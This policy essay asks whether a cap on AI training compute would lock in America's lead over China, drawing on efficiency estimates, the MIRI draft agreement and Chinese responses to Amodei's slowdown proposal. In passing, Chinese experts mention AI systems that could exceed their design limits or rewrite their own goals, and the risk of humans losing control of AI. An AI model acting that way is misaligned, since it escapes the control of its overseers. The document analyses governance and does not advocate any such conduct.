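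Gundlach and colleagues then compare a company whose spending on computation grows 3.57-fold a year with a developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). With these numbers, the company's advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and then declines, even though its spending keeps growing exponentially. A cap would stop this growth in spending, so if the argument is right, the gap should close faster under a cap than in their example.

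A small difference in error can still matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the larger developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks where the model must get each of several steps right. For example, a model that succeeds at 99 percent of steps will complete a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time, while one that succeeds at 98 percent will complete it about 36 percent of the time. Competition can also magnify a small difference, since a slightly faster runner can win nearly every race. A narrow lead could therefore be decisive in a contest between automated attackers and defenders of computer networks, even if ordinary users barely noticed it.

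They attribute the convergence to all models approaching the same target, the patterns in human writing. Their strongest reservation is that this argument may not hold for reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models skills that are not in that text. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, better pretrained models also gained more from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the argument might not hold there.

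Historical data does not settle whether a country that is behind could catch up under the same cap. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models in a fixed price range ($0.50 to $1 per million tokens) with the best models overall, they found remarkable convergence. But a leading company may have distilled a cheap model from an expensive one, so this is weak evidence about countries that have to train their own. They also compared models of similar size, using size as a very rough proxy for training compute. Those results were inconclusive, though the gap seemed constant or growing.

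The lag in Raschka's figures has not shrunk steadily either. At release, it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. However, a lag of the same length could now mean a smaller difference in ability than it once did.

A developer can come close to the leaders with little computation, as DeepSeek did with R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times their proposed ceiling of 10^24. If efficiency has tripled each year since R1's release in January 2025, a developer could already train an equally good model within that ceiling. But today's leading models are much better than R1, and a country restricted to the ceiling would be trying to catch up with those.

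### How a cap would affect better methods

Under a low cap, whether the trailing country can catch up depends on *a*, the annual growth in efficiency. The usual estimate of about threefold a year comes from a period when developers had more computing power every year. If research on methods needs large experiments, a cap would slow that research, and the leader's old models would stay ahead for longer.

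*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation researchers used to develop 36 improvements in pretraining. All were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, so they had proved useful in practice. For each one, Barnett added up the computation for the training runs in the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips.

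Barnett then asked which of these improvements researchers could still have developed under various limits. They could have developed about half under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter used negligible computation, often because they did the same arithmetic more efficiently and nobody had to train a model to check the result. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

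If each improvement had contributed equally and a cap eliminated half of them, efficiency would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and catching up from 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 would take 11 years instead of 5.7. This is only a rough estimate, because real improvements differ greatly in value.

The limits Barnett studied are also stricter than the caps in most proposals. They would restrict the total compute a researcher may use in a given period, while the MIRI ceiling applies to each run separately. A lab could run hundreds of experiments of 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP without exceeding that ceiling. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

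However, Barnett counted only successful, published experiments, and the failures before them may have used far more computation. A method that works in a small model can also fail in a large one, and the original experiments often did not test for this. This second problem matters less under a cap, because a developer limited to training runs of 10^24 FLOP needs to know only whether a method works at that size, and can legally test that.

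The experiments have also been getting bigger. Among improvements that required more than negligible computation, the computation used to develop them grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). If this continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP to develop. Researchers may have used more computation only because they had more. But if they had already found most of the improvements that needed little computation, a low cap would hurt more in future than it would have in the past.

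The usual estimate may also be too optimistic for a country restricted to small runs, because it could develop the same methods but would gain less from them. Cunningham and colleagues cite progress of 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for leading ones, and a run of 10^24 FLOP lies between the two. At the higher rate, the country would need 6.8 years to match the leader's old model, and at the lower rate, it would need the full 15. The wait would be shorter if efficiency is improving more than threefold a year, as MIRI thinks. At fivefold, it would be less than four years.

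Barnett's results also bear on whether the leader would keep better methods than the follower. He infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for this research. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 improvements catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although that count may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Barnett's inference is hard to reconcile with Parrack's estimate that more chips make research almost twice as fast. But Barnett looked only at open models and at pretraining, while Parrack considers a near future in which AI systems do much of the research, and how many of them a company can run depends directly on its chips.

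### What the MIRI draft would cede

Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, propose combining a cap with a ban on research into more efficient training. If the ban worked, it would remove the trailing country's main way to catch up. If efficiency grew only 10 percent a year, a country training at 10^24 FLOP would need about 65 years to match a model that took 5 × 10^26, and with no growth it would never match it.

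By this calculation, the draft would preserve the American lead in models while it was in force, because old models would stay in use. Yet Scher and colleagues themselves concede that the United States would give up its lead under the draft.

Both can be right, because a lead can mean having the best models today or being able to build better models than anyone else in the future. The United States would keep the first kind of lead. Without an agreement, American companies could use their seven- to ninefold advantage in chips to do larger training runs every year, and might reach much more powerful AI first. The draft would take away that prospect. The United States would be left with a fixed set of models that slowly became less special, and the chips to run more copies of them.

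Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so they are not asking it to give up much time. They also expect that if the United States and China agreed to stop but could not enforce this elsewhere, another country would reach the present frontier in a couple of years. A country outside the agreement could train at full scale while both members waited for better methods, and could overtake the leader's old models long before either member did so with a model the agreement allowed.

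The lead that the draft would preserve is also small now. If the agreement fixed the gap at Epoch AI's average for 2026, China would have to accept a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, possibly for decades. In most uses, that gap would matter less than the number of chips each country had. It could matter more in cybersecurity, where the measured gap is larger and the two countries' models might be used directly against each other.

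## Do trailing powers have reason to suspect a compute cap?

China would have good reason to suspect a low cap that let existing models stay in use, because it might need years to match the leader's best models while obeying it. It would have less reason to suspect a cap set above the size of today's training runs, because the leader would reach that limit first. Chinese critics of a slowdown have rarely distinguished between the two. Most were responding to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which asks the US government to keep advanced chips out of China but does not propose a compute cap.

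### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the reported remarks, Guo did not mention computing power or say whether China would ever accept limits on training.

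*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes a harsher reply to the commerce ministry, which supposedly called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) connects the ministry's remarks with American accusations of distillation, which the ministry was disputing that same week. ChinaTechNews is probably right, since other reports mention a reply to Amodei only from the foreign ministry.

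State newspapers went further than the diplomats. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China and excluding it from global AI governance. The editorial added that excluding China would increase the risk of people losing control of AI. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had accused the company of lobbying Washington to weaken its competitors. It attributed this to commercial pressure, citing an analysis in which Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's.

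The Global Times also interviewed scholars and industry analysts, some of whom spoke more directly about preserving a lead. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". In *GT Economic Investigates* (Global Times, 2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the front-runners wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". The interviewees may well believe what they said, but a state newspaper chose whom to quote, so the interviews are weak evidence of the range of opinion among Chinese academics.

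Liu Dian, also of Fudan, said such a barrier might work because established companies can afford safety tests and outside audits and newcomers often cannot, so the rules would slow competitors more than leaders. This is a reasonable worry about Amodei's plan, but it applies less to a compute cap. A developer whose training runs are well below the cap would give up nothing at first, although it might still have to pay for inspections.

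Li Yuhua's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) is the Chinese commentary closest to the test-ban comparison. Its title refers to a banquet in Chinese history at which the host's adviser plotted to kill the guest. Li writes that Amodei likened a speed limit on frontier AI to the American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons. As Li understands it, the United States would slow down somewhat for safety as long as China did not narrow the gap. If a joint slowdown relied on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, Li expects American standards to become the international template and restrict China's ability to catch up. Li also expects others to accuse China of neglecting safety if it refuses to join.

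Li also says that with more time between releases, a leader such as Anthropic could earn money from its existing products for longer and use more of its chips to serve customers. Yet Li thinks the slowdown would also give Elon Musk's xAI, which trails OpenAI and Anthropic, time to catch up. Li does not explain why a slowdown would help one trailing developer and hurt another. One difference is that xAI can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford, which suggests that export controls are a bigger problem for China than the slowdown.

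On 2 December, several senior Chinese AI experts discussed the American proposals at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, adds that he wanted restrictions to focus on making AI trustworthy. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026) reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

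Gao's objection would apply just as much to a cap that treated both countries fairly, and he did not argue that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, sounded more suspicious. He said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation.

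### Chinese support for cooperation and caution

At the same forum, Gao supported working with the United States, saying that cooperation would speed up progress in AI and that conflict would hurt both countries. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the discussion, warned that leading developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. *Beyond the AI race*, from Tsinghua's center for international security (CISS), calls for dialogue on safety standards and for crisis communication despite the rivalry.

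A few Chinese writers and AI experts have favored slowing down. In February 2026, an opinion article in China Daily, a state newspaper, said it was "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety. It said countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. Chinese weapons scientists made a similar argument in 1993, when they said the countries that had conducted the most nuclear tests should stop testing first. In 2023, the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that some experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported an open letter calling for a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4.

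MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements. In one, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI was looking for encouraging signs, and none of these people speaks for the government on arms control. But their statements show that some Chinese experts would discuss a slowdown on its merits, especially if the leader went first.

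### American statements that feed suspicion

Amodei assured readers that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He was probably trying to reassure Americans who would reject any plan that helped China, but Chinese readers can see such promises too. Supporters of the test ban faced a similar problem in the 1990s and also promised that the United States would stay ahead.

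Amodei was more direct about chips. He asked the government not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centers in other countries. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by People's Daily. Chen Qingrui also cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democratic countries to limit any slowdown so that their companies kept their lead over China.

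Amodei nevertheless wrote that a global slowdown would require Chinese cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst, told the Global Times that this contradicted the call for restrictions. The two aims are compatible if a large lead makes China more willing to cooperate, as Anthropic argued in its May paper on 2028. The company expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage, and says a lead would help democracies "achieve favorable terms" with authoritarian states. In its preferred scenario, China would take until 2029 or 2030 to match the abilities of American models released in 2028.

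The paper also says that tighter export controls would "lower China's compute ceiling". That ceiling is effectively a compute cap on China alone, enforced by restricting chip supply instead of by treaty. A Chinese negotiator would therefore want to know whether a joint cap would replace the existing export controls or add to them.

Even so, a joint cap might suit China better than the future Anthropic prefers, in which the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year without an agreement, a 12-month lead is a ninefold difference and a 24-month lead is an 81-fold difference. A cap that froze the gap at four months would keep the difference at about twofold.

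An agreement looks less attractive to China if it expects to keep catching up without one. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites a Stanford index that put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent in March 2026, and argues that a country closing the gap does not typically agree to slow down. Anthropic, by contrast, says that executives at leading Chinese companies worry about falling further behind because they lack chips. If those executives are right, their government has more reason to welcome a cap than its newspapers suggest.

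### The opposite fear

Many American politicians worry that a slowdown would cost the United States its lead. On 13 September, President Trump dismissed calls for one, saying the country was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would forfeit the American edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but thought staying ahead was important, according to Qi. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too.

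Americans and Chinese could each be right about a different agreement. The table shows which country would have more reason to object to each design, compared with a future in which both train without limits and the gap between them stays about the same.

| Design | Who has more reason to object? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cap far below today's runs, with old models still in use | China | It may take years to match the leader's old models legally |
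| The same low cap, with models above it retired | United States | Both countries start again from the same limit |
| Cap somewhat above today's runs | United States | The leader reaches the limit first and then has to wait |
| Waiting periods for American companies only | United States | Chinese developers can keep advancing |
| Cap that inspectors cannot enforce | Whichever country complies | The other can train larger models in secret |
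| Joint cap with strict chip controls | China | The leader can run its models on many more chips |

Several of these effects could occur together. For example, chip controls might offset an American delay and leave the gap about the same. Amodei's plan combines chip controls with a delay for roughly this reason. Americans would still have to trust that smuggling and distillation would not undo the controls, and Chinese officials would see a slowdown that left the US lead almost intact.

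Americans would probably demand thorough inspections before trusting a cap, especially since Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. But Li regards monitoring computing power as one way the United States would impose its rules. The MIRI draft proposes joint inspection teams, which would address part of this objection by giving China the same access to American data centers.

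### Three grounds for suspicion

A trailing power might suspect a cap because of its own effects, the export controls that accompany it, or doubts that the leader will comply and stay in the agreement. Chinese critics often combine these complaints, but an agreement would have to address each one differently.

The effect of a cap depends on how high it is set and what happens to old models. Xin was not discussing the MIRI draft, but his warning about locking in advantages fits it fairly well. The warning does not fit a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which would stop the leader first. Chinese negotiators could therefore address this problem by changing the cap's terms, without having to trust the United States more.

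Export controls give China a stronger reason for suspicion, because they already exist and may become stricter. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to extend the controls to the remote use of chips in foreign data centers, where Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their leading models. The Senate had not passed the bill by May.

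Under a low cap, those chips would be useful mainly for running old models. The United States might then find it harder to justify the controls as a way to prevent large training runs, since the agreement would already forbid such runs. It could still defend the controls as insurance in case China broke the agreement, an argument that could apply indefinitely.

The order of Amodei's plan may add to the problem. Democratic countries would coordinate first and a global agreement would come later, although he says the steps need not follow strictly in that order. China might then have to join under rules that others had already written. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that his approach relies on a closed group of states and leaves universal participation as a later hope, while the risks would affect everyone.

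Doubts about compliance are common in the Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wanted only the others to do so. The newspaper pointed to Anthropic's purchases of computing power, including a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years and a $45 billion agreement with Nscale, a data center company. These purchases show that the leader is preparing to use much more computing power whatever happens. They are still consistent with Amodei's plan, because it permits training and the company also needs chips to serve customers.

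Later events count somewhat against Ma's prediction. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in essays published on 30 November that their companies had slowed their work. Anthropic was using its delay of at least six weeks to protect its model weights, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. But six weeks is short, and no Chinese inspector could check what the companies did. Better-protected weights are also harder to steal, which helps preserve Anthropic's lead.

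A company's promise would not bind the American government, and neither Trump nor Johnson supports a moratorium. The United States would also have less to lose than China by leaving a cap agreement. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could use its much larger data centers to train a new leading model before China finished a fifth of its own run.

### Terms that could answer the suspicion

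Negotiators could weaken the premises of the lock-in argument by changing what the agreement permits. Each change would require the United States, as the leader, to give something up, so it would probably resist all of them to some extent.

Retiring every model above the cap would remove the leader's stock of assets, or at least the most important part. American companies would object to losing the products that earn most of their revenue while downloaded copies of Chinese models remained in circulation. They would also lose computer security tools. Anthropic says that with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

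The leader could instead share its old models, which would give the trailing power an equal stock legally. Anthropic would probably object, because it warns in its paper that China could have used a model like Mythos Preview to break into critical American infrastructure if it had developed one first, and that anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Sharing only older models would reduce the danger, but a year-old model would be of little use to China today, because its own are only months behind. Under a low cap, a two-year-old American model might still be better than anything China could legally train, so a promise to share models after two years would be worth much more than it would today.

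Limits on post-training would address the premise that the work a cap still allows benefits the country with better models more. Developers would reply that they also use post-training to correct dangerous behavior, which is part of what Amodei wants to do with the extra time. An exemption for safety work would help, but inspectors would then need to determine a training run's purpose as well as its size. These limits would also do little about the leader's advantage in chips, because it could still improve its results with more inference.

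Another possible concession is to let Chinese developers distill American models, which would give them a legal way to catch up. Anthropic calls the current practice "systematic industrial espionage" and says it lets Chinese companies benefit from billions of dollars of American investment. A license fee might address the financial complaint, but not the security one. Chhabra (2025) told senators on Anthropic's behalf that since September 2025 the company had refused access to any business with a Chinese majority owner, wherever it operated.

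Easier access to chips would reduce the leader's advantage in inference and experiments. Under a high cap, it would also help the trailing power reach the limit sooner. Chhabra gave the American objection in testimony, calling access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. An agreement could limit chip sales to data centers under international inspection. But China could still expel the inspectors and keep the chips, whereas the United States could withdraw access to a model sold over the internet.

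An expiry date would limit how long the leader's old models stayed out of reach. A leader worried about safety might object that the cap could expire before researchers had solved the problems that justified it. Both countries would also prepare large training runs for the expiry date, and the United States would have many more chips. Anthropic expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. If that gap keeps growing, China would be free of the cap when it expired but in a worse position for the race that followed, unless the agreement also eased chip controls.

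### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI safety during this dispute, though their talks have apparently covered much narrower questions. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they planned to discuss frontier AI risks in mid-September, before Trump and Xi met. Kanchwala reports that after the leaders' Washington summit later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents.

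Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November, and by early December it was unclear whether either arrangement was working. Kanchwala mentions no discussion of compute limits in September or November. Officials could have raised them in private, but neither arrangement, as announced, would restrict how much compute a country may use for training.

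Reporting incidents is easier to accept than a cap because it does not require either country to give up a lead or stop catching up. It could also help each government learn whether the other reports honestly. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong urged both sides to put the mechanism into practice. He said they still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report to do so.
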